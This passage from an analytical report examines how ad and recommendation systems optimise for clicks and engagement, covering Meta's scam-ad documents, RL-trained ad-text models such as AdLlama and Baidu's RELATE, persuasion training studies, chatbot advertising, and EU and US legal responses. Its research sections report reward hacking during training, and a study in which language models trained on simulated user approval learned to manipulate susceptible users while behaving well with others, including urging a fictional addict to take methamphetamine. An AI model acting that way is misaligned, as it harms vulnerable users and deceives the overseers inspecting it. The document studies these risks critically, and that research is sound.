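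Older people and members of minority groups were especially likely to receive the problematic ads. Advertisers may have aimed some of them at those groups, but they requested no specific audience for 22 per cent of the problematic ads. Ali and colleagues infer that Facebook's own system contributed significantly to the uneven distribution. The study had only 132 participants, so the size of the differences is uncertain. It recorded who saw the ads but not whether they lost money or felt worse afterwards.

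### Scam ads and the people who click on them

In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about fraudulent ads (Horwitz, 2025, *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show*). According to the documents, Meta had projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day.

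According to the documents, users who click on scam ads are also likely to see more of them, because the personalisation system treats the click as a sign of interest. For example, if a widower clicks on an ad for a fake investment scheme, the ranking model raises its estimate of his interest in similar ads, and those ads then win more of the auctions to be shown to him.

Horwitz reports that Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95 per cent certain of fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more for ads. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said this was meant to make suspected scammers less competitive in the auction. Higher prices should reduce the number of scam ads, but Meta collects more from each suspect who still wins an auction, and the scammers who can best afford the surcharge are those who take the most money from each victim.

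According to the documents, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was also barred, in the first half of 2025, from taking actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of revenue. Stone said that this figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit.

Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view that distorted its approach to fraud. It called the 10 per cent estimate rough and overly inclusive, because the figure also covered many legitimate ads. It also said that users' reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent in eighteen months and that it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. This reply does not refute the account of personalisation, even if the true share of revenue was much lower than 10 per cent.

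The scam documents are the best available evidence that an ad system sends harmful ads to the people most likely to fall for them. Unlike the audits, they come from inside the company, and the harm is clear because victims lose money. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2025 that the company's platforms were involved in a third of successful scams in the United States, though that figure isn't limited to ads. The documents don't show that the system detects emotions. A person may click on a fake investment out of loneliness, greed, hope or curiosity, and the model can use the click without distinguishing between them.

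### Where the chain breaks

The table grades the main evidence by the four steps needed to prove emotional targeting.

| Evidence | Emotion inferred | Offered to advertisers | Ads delivered on it | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Facebook document | Yes, at least for groups | Presented to one bank | Not shown | Not shown |
| Wynn-Williams's testimony | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged, without a specific case | Not shown |
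| Facebook staff messages | Research mentioned | Not shown | Staff couldn't rule it out | Not shown |
| New York Times ads | Predicted from the article | Yes | Yes | Ads performed better |
| Personality-matched ads | Personality, not emotion | Researchers used likes | Yes, on personality | More purchases, but the cause is disputed |
| Audits of delivery | Not tested | Not needed | Skewed by gender, race and age | Not measured |
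| Meta's scam-ad documents | Not shown | Not needed | Yes, on past clicks | Financial losses, but the share due to personalisation is unknown |

The largest gap, in the third column for the Facebook cases, is that no public record connects a particular ad on Facebook or Instagram to an emotional state the company had inferred in the person who saw it. Such a record may exist, since the platform logs which ad it showed, to whom and when, but outsiders can't inspect the logs. And if a model uses mood only through thousands of behavioural details, even the logs might not contain anything labelled as an emotion.

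There is also no good estimate of how much a person's mood changes the ads they receive. The loan example assumes the model predicts eight times as many clicks from one group as from another. The real difference in predicted clicks between a person's bad evening and a good one could be large, or too small to affect the auction. No one has measured whether ads that reach people at low moments lead to more purchases they regret, or leave a teenager feeling worse about how she looks.

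Outside researchers could investigate the second gap with existing methods. They could ask volunteers several times a day how they feel and record every ad they see, as Ali and colleagues did for three months. Comparing each volunteer's bad days with their good days would control for fixed differences such as age and income. To study harm, a browser extension could replace sensitive ads with neutral ones during a random half of the volunteers' low moments, and the researchers could ask a month later what the volunteers had bought and whether they were glad they had bought it. This experiment would need many volunteers, because purchases are rare, and it would miss ads inside phone apps unless the platforms cooperated.

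## Language models trained on ad response

The ad systems described so far, including GEM, choose among ads that already exist. An auction can select an ad that frightens campers with a noise at 3 a.m. only if a copywriter has thought of it. A language model trained on ad response could write that ad itself, because training makes it more likely to produce wording that resembles past successes, even in sentences nobody has proposed. Real platforms stop short of the extreme in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem partly because they can rank only the items people have made, and a model that writes new ones loosens that restriction.

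### How Meta trained AdLlama

In November 2023 Meta released a tool that uses a language model to suggest variations of an advertiser's text. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore the suggestions and run up to five versions, and Meta's delivery system favours those that perform best. Meta trained the first models behind the tool to imitate sample rewrites, which contractors or a larger language model had produced from instructions such as "make clear", "pose as a question" or "empathize".

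*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes a successor called AdLlama, which Meta trained on clicks. Some advertisers had already been testing several human-written texts for one ad, with the same picture, title and audience settings. The researchers took texts that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times, paired those from the same ad, and marked the text with the higher click rate in each pair as the winner. This gave them about 7 million pairs.

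They then trained a *reward model*, which gives each text a score *r*. Training adjusts the scores so that the gap between them predicts the winner:

P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

When two ads have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent probability of winning, and a gap of 0.28 gives the higher-scoring ad a 57 per cent probability. The reward model picked the winner in about 57 per cent of pairs it had not seen in training, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

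Chance explains part of this low figure. Suppose one text has a true click rate of 3 per cent and another 3.3 per cent. After 2,000 showings each, they can expect 60 and 66 clicks, but the better text will get more clicks only about 70 per cent of the time. Even a judge who always picked the better text would disagree with about 30 per cent of the labels for pairs like this.

The labels may also reflect who saw each text. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in click rate directly to the wording, because everything else about the two ads was the same. But if divergent delivery sent one version to keener shoppers, the reward model learned to score that version's wording higher.

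In the last stage, AdLlama wrote new variations, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring text more likely. The algorithm maximised

score − β × drift − α × length

Drift measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and β and α set the size of the penalties on drift and length respectively. Suppose β is 0.1 and α is 0.01. A plain text with a score of 1.0, a drift of 1 and a length of 40 gets a reward of 1.0 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.5. A more enticing text with a score of 1.3, a drift of 4 and a length of 60 gets 1.3 − 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.3, so training favours the plain one.

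The penalties are needed because the reward model is a proxy for clicks. Jiang and colleagues added the length penalty to stop the texts from growing too long. They report in their supplement that after a certain number of training steps, the score kept rising while the text became irrelevant or repetitive. Engineers call this *reward hacking*, and it is an example of Goodhart's law in training. To deal with it, the researchers used a small number of human comparisons and a second reward model, trained on different data, to choose a saved version of the model.

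These checks are good at catching gibberish, but they are less likely to catch a fluent ad that draws clicks by making readers anxious, because a second reward model trained on clicks would probably also score it highly.

### The test on Facebook

From February to April 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the better of the two imitation models. The average click rate was about 3.1 per cent with the imitation model and 3.3 per cent with AdLlama, a relative increase of 6.7 per cent (p = 0.03). The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 13 per cent. Because both groups had a language model, the test doesn't show whether AdLlama writes better ads than people do.

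Advertisers with AdLlama also created more ad variations, 19.9 on average compared with 16.8, but they did not create more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The additional variations also gave the delivery system more versions to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may have come from selection rather than better writing.

A footnote in the paper acknowledges that clicks are a proxy for the true goal, conversions, which are too rare to give a clear signal. Neither the main results nor the supplement reports conversions, or any outcome for the people who saw the ads. The paper still calls the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, which would follow only if the additional clicks were worth something. For every 10,000 showings, AdLlama raises clicks from 310 to 330. If 5 per cent of the original 310 clicks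 led to a sale, the advertiser would make 15.5 sales. If the rate among the 330 fell below 4.7 per cent, the advertiser would get more clicks but fewer sales.

Jiang and colleagues don't analyse which wording AdLlama came to prefer, so the study can't show whether AdLlama's ads were more emotional. Negative words raised clicks in the Upworthy experiments, which gives some reason to check. The advertiser has to approve each text, which should keep out many falsehoods, but an advertiser who wants clicks has little reason to reject a text that gets them by worrying readers.

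AdLlama learned from human-written ads in a single round. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of machine-written ads back into training, so that a model could try formats absent from the historical data.

### Live feedback and constraints

*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an Alibaba system that writes product titles for a shopping platform and learns from live tests of them. A language model given only a simple prompt wrote titles that drew 9.8 per cent fewer clicks than the human-written ones. The researchers then generated five titles for each of 200,000 products, imitating the style of successful titles, and tested them on shoppers for two weeks. They trained the model on the titles that beat the human-written version, giving more weight to large wins and to wins that a duplicate test confirmed.

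In a further two-week test, titles from the trained model drew 4.8 per cent more clicks than the human-written ones. The gain across the whole platform was 1.1 per cent, and revenue per thousand views rose by a similar amount. Some of the change may have helped shoppers, because many of the human-written titles were strings of keywords and the new ones were easier to read. But clicks were the only measure of success in training.

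Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, optimises for conversions and adds constraints. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write search ads, rewarding it for predicted conversions, varied wording and several kinds of quality. They added the rewards one at a time to see what each did.

| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversions per showing | Diversity score | Accuracy, relevance and compliance score |
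|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Predicted conversions added | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| Diversity added | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| Accuracy, relevance and compliance added | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Same rewards, with some penalties tied to particular words | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Rewarding the model for predicted conversions more than tripled them, but the ads became repetitive and less accurate, relevant and compliant. Using a proxy closer to what advertisers want therefore didn't keep the ads truthful. The constraints fixed these problems, but the final system kept less than a quarter of the gain in predicted conversions.

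That probably overstates how much the constraints reduce performance. The 0.450 per cent is a prediction by the model whose scores the training was designed to raise, and part of it may be reward hacking. Wang and colleagues report no live test of the unconstrained version. In live use, the constrained system raised conversions per showing by 9.2 per cent over an older production model, and the share of its texts that passed Baidu's compliance checks rose from 73 to 94 per cent. The compliance rewards discourage exaggerated and misleading claims, but none of the rewards penalises frightening or shaming the reader with something true.

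### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models for persuasion makes them less honest. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The title refers to an essay in which Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value.

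For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Another language model then played 20 audience members, based on short character sketches, and each chose the message they preferred. One version of the training taught the writing model to imitate the winning messages, and the other also taught it to predict the audience's comments. The prompts told the model to stay faithful to the source material throughout.

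El and Zou then used a stronger language model to check about 1,000 new messages per task for harmful content. The table gives the percentage it flagged.

| Behaviour | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
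| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Most of the rates rose, but the relative increases sound more alarming than the absolute ones. Misrepresentation by Qwen rose by 57 per cent, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. The largest relative rise, 189 per cent for disinformation on social media, was from about 17 posts to 49. One flagged pitch described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

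The results also fit only loosely the idea of a bargain in which models perform better by becoming less honest. When Qwen was trained on winning sales pitches, its misrepresentation rose, but its win rate against the untrained model was only 0.08 percentage points above an even split. Llama did better on social media after training, yet its disinformation fell. The abstract reports a 4.9 per cent gain in votes alongside rises of 22.3 per cent in disinformation and 12.5 per cent in populist language, but the gain comes from Llama and the rises from Qwen.

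El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. On average, misrepresentation and populist language rose again, by 18 and 19 per cent. Disinformation in elections didn't change, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

Only one check of the training's success involved people, who compared sales descriptions written by Llama before and after training. They preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 per cent. The result is less certain than the statistical test implies, because the test treated the choices as independent although they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs. The result does suggest that training a model to please simulated customers can make its descriptions more appealing to real ones, but it doesn't show that people preferred the misleading descriptions in particular, and nobody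 bought anything. A real customer can return a case that turns out not to be silicone, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users may penalise invented claims.

The experiment provides some evidence that training for persuasion can make a model deceptive, but little evidence about emotional manipulation. The disinformation check flagged only numbers that did not appear in the source. The populism check, which flagged charged phrases such as "take back", came closest of the checks to measuring emotion, but such phrases can express anger that suits the facts. To study emotional manipulation, researchers would have to measure what readers felt, whether the feeling suited the facts, and whether it changed their choice.

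### Training on users' approval

Models trained to win approval in conversation provide more direct evidence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, similar to the thumbs-up ratings people give chatbots. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when that earned approval. In one exchange, a model told a fictional recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week.

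Even when only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. An inspector could easily miss this, because a random sample of 100 conversations would contain only two with susceptible users on average, and about 13 per cent of such samples would contain none. Further safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

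The researchers wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation, so the study can't show how often real users would reward such behaviour. Its models also had an advantage over AdLlama, which writes text for a whole audience and has no information about the individual reader. With AdLlama, any targeting of vulnerable people has to come from the delivery system. A chatbot can do the targeting as well as the writing, because the user tells it about their situation.

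### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began showing ads to some ChatGPT users in February 2026. By late October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August.

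Reports differ on which conversations OpenAI uses to choose ads. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) quotes the launch announcement, in which OpenAI said it matched ads to the current topic, past chats and past responses to ads. Advertisers received only totals, such as the number of views or clicks. In August, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that ads on the free and cheapest paid plans depended on the current conversation, and not on past chats or ChatGPT's stored memories of the user. The policy may have changed or may differ between countries.

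The ad system runs separately from the one that writes ChatGPT's replies. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that software turns the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries to find possible ads, while a specially trained language model reads the chat and nominates candidates. The system then holds an auction, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). OpenAI says that advertising doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers, which would make ChatGPT more like a search engine with ads beside the results than a salesperson.

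*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) suggests why the separation matters. In the experiment, 179 people used a chatbot with no ads, with labelled ads woven into its answers, or with unlabelled ones. Participants had trouble noticing the ads, and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive. A company that judged such a chatbot by its ratings would have concluded that hidden advertising improved it. The unlabelled ads also meet Susser and colleagues' condition that manipulation is covert, though hiding an ad doesn't make its appeal emotional.

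OpenAI's placement rules also help to keep ads out of "emotionally vulnerable, sensitive, or otherwise unsuitable contexts", according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). To apply these rules, the system has to judge whether a conversation is emotionally vulnerable, and a company could use the same judgement to aim ads at vulnerable people. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this. Its rules on what advertisers may promote are still changing. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes between March and August, the latest of which allowed some ads in the sensitive fields of health and finance.

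Advertisers have long struggled to measure whether their ads work, and they still do with ads in ChatGPT. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reports that the ads drew clicks at a reasonable rate but that problems arose after the click. OpenAI now makes it easier for advertisers to send conversion data, and is exploring experiments that compare sales between regions. It cites WeightWatchers as an early success because the company paid 15.3 per cent less per new customer than through search ads, though some of those customers might have joined anyway.

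Meta uses its chatbot differently, to target ads elsewhere. In October 2025 it announced that from mid-December it would use conversations with Meta AI to personalise posts and ads on its other services, though not at first in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Someone who chats about hiking might see ads for boots. Meta said it wouldn't choose ads based on conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics. Its examples didn't include loneliness or break-ups, which people also discuss with chatbots.

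In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks on an ad chat with a bot that represents the business (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*). Such an agent could learn about a customer's worries and adapt its pitch to them in the same conversation. If a business trained its agent on sales, the agent would have much the same opportunity to single out susceptible users as the models that learned to do so. OpenAI's announcement doesn't suggest that anyone is training the agents this way.

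## Attempts to correct the objective by platforms, courts and regulators

Large platforms probably stopped ranking by engagement alone around 2014 or 2015, according to Jonathan Stray, a Berkeley researcher who studies recommender systems. Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, interviewed him and Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee, about a workshop where people from eight platforms had discussed alternatives. Participants agreed that engagement ranking helps retention, but that low-quality items often draw high engagement and that giving quality more weight tends to improve retention in the long run. Iyer said engagement still dominates their ranking formulas.

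### Quality terms and surveys

Most repairs add a term to the ranking score. The platform pays people to label items as clickbait or sensational, or asks some users what they thought of a post, and trains a model to predict the answer for every other item. With a survey, the new score might be

score = engagement score + *w* × P(user would call the item worth their time)

Suppose the cousin's holiday photos have an engagement score of 0.40 and the neighbour's furious post about parking has 0.65. The user has a 70 per cent chance of calling the photos worth her time and a 30 per cent chance of saying so about the parking post. If *w*, the weight on that chance, is 0.5, the parking post still ranks higher, by 0.80 to 0.75. The photos rank higher only when *w* exceeds 0.625. A company can therefore truthfully say that it ranks by what users say they value while the feed barely changes.

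Putting the photos first lowers predicted engagement by 0.25 points. It also introduces a new proxy, stated approval, which has its own faults. Only some people answer surveys, and in the audit of Twitter, ranking by what users said they wanted favoured posts from their own political side.

A clickbait classifier replaces clicks with the judgement of paid raters as the measure of a headline, which gives creators a reason to look for teasing headlines that raters let through. The classifier reduces clicks at first but, as Facebook found, usually improves retention.

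Another fix, used by both Facebook and Instagram, is a small X on each post. Tapping it removes the post and signals to the ranking system that the user didn't want it. Stray told Hendrix that only 1 or 2 per cent of people use most feed controls, but that many more use this one, and that it agrees well with survey answers. The signal is easy to collect, but people can also dismiss a post because it is upsetting and true, like the report of lead in the tap water.

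*Bridging-based ranking* favours items that people on opposing sides both like. A simple version would multiply the approval rates of two groups. An article liked by 90 per cent of Republicans and 10 per cent of Democrats would score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while one liked by 55 per cent of each would score about 0.30. The same formula would give a low score to a post that matters a great deal to one group but bores the other, so the platform risks losing the people who came for such posts.

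Two other platforms told the workshop that, like Facebook, they had dropped some engagement terms for political and health posts. This removes a bad proxy but does not replace it with a better one. Iyer would prefer platforms to also reward good political posts, rather than just show fewer political posts.

Companies are slow to adopt such repairs partly because ordinary tests are too short to show the benefit. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of tests a day and use a *holdout group* to measure the combined effect of many changes. The company leaves the users in this group out of its changes for a long period. In 2019 Facebook ran the Minimum Integrity Holdout, which removed the quality terms from some users' feeds. These users used the platform less. According to Iyer, quality terms reduced engagement at first and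 took two years to show a benefit, which makes them hard to justify to managers whose bonuses depend on quarterly results.

### How Google came to show fewer ads

Google found a similar delay in search advertising. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google's search ads group measured *ads blindness*, a learned tendency to ignore ads.

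If Google shows one group of users 10 per cent more ads than another for three months, the two groups' clicks will differ because they see different ads, and perhaps also because the first group is learning to ignore them. Running the test for longer doesn't separate these effects, because seasons and software updates change the effect of seeing different ads by more than the entire effect of learning. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore showed both groups the same ads at the end of the test. If the first group then clicks on 2.85 per cent of ads and the second on 3 per cent, the first group's 5 per cent lower click rate must come from what it learned.

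That result is available only after the test ends. To track the learning during the test, the researchers also picked a new group each day from people who normally saw the usual number of ads, and gave them the heavier load for that day only. That day, the new group and the long-exposed group saw the same ads and differed only in what they had seen before.

Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along roughly the same curve:

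learned change after *t* days = final change × (1 − e^(−*kt*))

Here *k* is the rate of learning. If, to take an invented figure, half the change happened in 60 days, a 90-day test would capture about 65 per cent of it. The measured drop of 5 per cent would then imply a final drop of about 7.7 per cent.

The effect on revenue follows from a simple identity:

revenue = searches × ads per search × clicks per ad × price per click

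Suppose that showing 10 per cent more ads immediately lowers clicks per ad by 4 per cent, because the additional ads are less relevant. Revenue in an ordinary test rises by 5.6 per cent (1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056). Once users have learned to ignore more of the ads, clicks per ad fall by a further 7.7 per cent, leaving revenue 2.5 per cent below its original level (1.056 × 0.923 ≈ 0.975).

In 2011 Google acted on its results by changing the auction's ranking formula to account for the long-term effect of showing an ad, giving more weight to users' satisfaction after they click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, and call the belief that more ads bring more money "misguided" in the long term.

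Google's new proxy is people's future willingness to click on ads. It corrected a Goodhart failure that hurt Google, and users benefited because neither they nor Google wanted bad ads. But an ad that people keep clicking on and never learn to regret would still do well, whatever its effect on them. The researchers worked for the group whose revenue was at stake, though they checked their method in several ways, including whether larger changes produced larger effects.

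Optimising over a long horizon also carries a risk, because simulated recommenders that counted future clicks learned to change their users' tastes. Hohnhold and colleagues had few long experiments to learn from and chose simple, interpretable models, which makes such a strategy less likely to develop unnoticed.

### European rules on manipulation and profiling

Companies have little reason to make corrections that would lose them money even in the long run, so those are left to the law. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system has the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, and causes or is reasonably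 likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The second ban might cover the beauty ad that a model showed to a teenager after she deleted a selfie, even if nobody meant to exploit her, because the effect can be enough. Significant harm would be harder to show. One needless purchase is unlikely to qualify, but months of ads that worsen an eating disorder might. The sleepless man who buys a useless remedy has a weaker case because a passing mood is not on the list of vulnerabilities. He would have to rely on the first ban and show that the technique was purposefully manipulative or deceptive.

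The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 treat ordinary personalised advertising as lawful. The Commission doesn't consider ads that suit a user's preferences inherently manipulative, unless they use the banned techniques or exploit vulnerabilities. One example of exploitation is an algorithm that targets ads for predatory financial products at people in poor districts who are in serious financial trouble. The high-interest loan ad is similar, but the lender asked to reach everyone, and the ranking model directed the ad to people short of money without being instructed to.

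The Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors, and from using sensitive data, such as health or political opinions, to profile anyone for ads. An ad system can still multiply bids by predicted action rates, but it may not base those predictions on a 15-year-old's deleted selfies. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, though the default feed will matter more if most users ignore this option, as they ignore other controls.

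The same law requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to users' mental well-being, and the Commission has used this duty against addictive design. In 2024 TikTok agreed to withdraw from the European Union a scheme that gave users points for watching and liking videos, and the Commission opened a case against Meta over addictive design. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations breached the law, and suggested that TikTok would have to adapt the recommender itself.

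The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors advise platforms to give more weight to what young users say they want than to what they click on. Following this advice would directly change the ranking objective, but the guidelines aren't binding. In the same month, the Commission began consulting on a Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law on addictive design, manipulative interfaces and unfair personalisation.

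### New Mexico's verdict and order

In the United States, the main cases of 2026 concerned feeds and app features more than the ranking of ads. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. The same month, a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had misled young people in New Mexico about the risks of its platforms. The jury counted 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

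After a second trial, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in August that Meta had also helped to create a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) uses Meta's own comparison with a factory, treating posts and ads as the product and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

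Much of the evidence came from Meta's own documents. "Teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms," according to an internal presentation from June 2023. Another presentation, from 2020, linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent. In a 2019 internal test, teenagers made up 26 per cent of the people Meta's systems recommended to suspected groomers.

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund over and above the jury's penalties, of which $420 million is for treatment. The state had proposed a 15-year programme. He limited it to five years and reduced the amount because other companies share responsibility. He also ordered changes for users under 18 in New Mexico:

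- no push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours, except for messages from people they know and urgent alerts
- hidden like counts, unless a parent agrees to show them
- a limit of 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram
- no recommendation of their accounts to adults they aren't connected to

Biedscheid refused to order any change to the design or implementation of Meta's algorithms. The state's expert, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, had testified that Meta could give more weight to safety and well-being, ask users more often what they value, and measure effects over longer periods. But Biedscheid found the state's requests "vague and aspirational", and compared granting them to putting a factory into receivership. He also declined to restrict infinite scroll and autoplay, because competitors use them too and restricting only Meta could damage its business.

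Biedscheid wrote that he was concerned with whether young people's use of an app is problematic, not just how often they use it. But a court, like a platform, needs something it can measure, and he could write an enforceable limit only in hours. Under that limit, a teenager could spend 80 miserable hours a month on Instagram but not 100 good ones.

The order's practical effect is uncertain. It applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the new features, and Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The state's attorney general expects the appeal to take "months, if not years", News From The States reports.

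### Speech and causation

Critics of holding platforms liable for their feeds argue that choosing and arranging posts is a form of editing. If courts can punish a platform for a harmful arrangement, the platform may suppress lawful posts to protect itself. Meta relied on Section 230, a federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post.

The First Judicial District Court answered that the state was suing over Meta's features, not anyone's posts. It followed courts elsewhere that had allowed similar claims. In a case against TikTok, for example, Nevada's supreme court reasoned that a company's duty to provide a reasonably safe app doesn't depend on which posts it removes.

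This answer works better for liability than for remedies. The court also cited a federal appeals decision about a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a dangerous challenge to her. The appeals court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expression, which put it outside Section 230 because that law protects only against liability for other people's words. But the First Amendment protects a company's own expression. Biedscheid found that algorithmic recommendations can create harmful feedback loops, but concluded that ordering Meta to change them would probably violate both Section 230 and the First Amendment.

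Meta's other main objection was that the state had mistaken correlation for cause. In 2023, New Mexico high-school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36 per cent more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less. The state's expert Zachary Ward adjusted survey data for other factors and estimated that 26 per cent of young people with such symptoms would not have had them without social media.

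Epidemiologists usually calculate a figure of this kind, called an attributable fraction, as

*p*(*R* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*R* − 1))

where *p* is the share of people exposed and *R* is their risk relative to everyone else's. If half of all students were heavy users and *R* were 1.36, the fraction would be 0.18 ÷ 1.18, or about 15 per cent. This assumes that heavy use causes the whole difference in risk. If half the difference arose because unhappy teenagers spend more time on their phones, the fraction would be only about 8 per cent. Adjusting for other factors helps, but a survey taken at one moment can't show which came first.

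Three of Meta's experts testified that studies have not definitively established that social media causes mental harm. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh surveys, experiments, clinical experience and Meta's documents together. He also noted that none of the three regularly treats patients, though this has little bearing on a statistical question. His stronger point was that under New Mexico law a cause need not be the only one, as long as it contributes significantly to the harm, and a defendant is responsible even if the people it harms were already vulnerable.

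The case that Meta designed its apps to maximise engagement is much stronger than the case for any particular percentage. Ward's figures describe exposure to social media in general, not to Meta's ranking. One of the state's witnesses told the court that experiments confirm the harm, but the pooled deactivation trials found no significant effect. Those trials don't settle whether social media harms children, and a court has to decide before the research is complete.

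### The settlement with 47 states

Meta settled with most other states on 26 August, about a week into a federal trial in Oakland. The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and provides for up to $17.1 billion in payments, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Florida refused to settle, and its attorney general called the payouts "peanuts", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

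Meta will block teenagers from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day and from midnight to 6 a.m. It will also hide like counts by default and mute notifications during school hours. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that Meta has six months, until about the end of February 2027, to make the product changes. An independent auditor will check compliance. Most terms last ten years, but the daily limit and night block initially last five, according to CyberInsider.

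About $12 billion of the money is guaranteed. According to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026), Meta will pay the other $5 billion only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap reach similar settlements. Meta's time limits would also become stricter if competitors adopted comparable ones. These conditions address the risk that a company that restricts itself alone may lose users to its rivals, which had worried Biedscheid and appeared in the experiment on toxic posts. It's unusual for a defendant to agree to pay more if its competitors settle, but Meta may think it worth the money to have them under the same limits.

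Even the full $17.1 billion, spread over ten years, comes to an annual sum of about 1 per cent of Meta's 2024 revenue. Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement* (2026) argues that the design terms matter more than the money, because a limit built into the product works without a teenager or parent having to find it and turn it on. The low use of optional controls supports this argument.

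### Changing the ranking or limiting exposure

One way to compare these measures is to imagine the same user opening the same app with the same posts and ads available. A measure alters the ranking if it would change what she sees first; otherwise it alters only how long or when she looks, or how much she knows about the risks.

| Measure | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Quality terms, surveys and bridging | The ranking score, if their weight is large enough |
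| Google's long-term metric | The ranking score, in favour of long-term ad revenue |
| EU ban on profiling minors for ads | The data that ad ranking may use |
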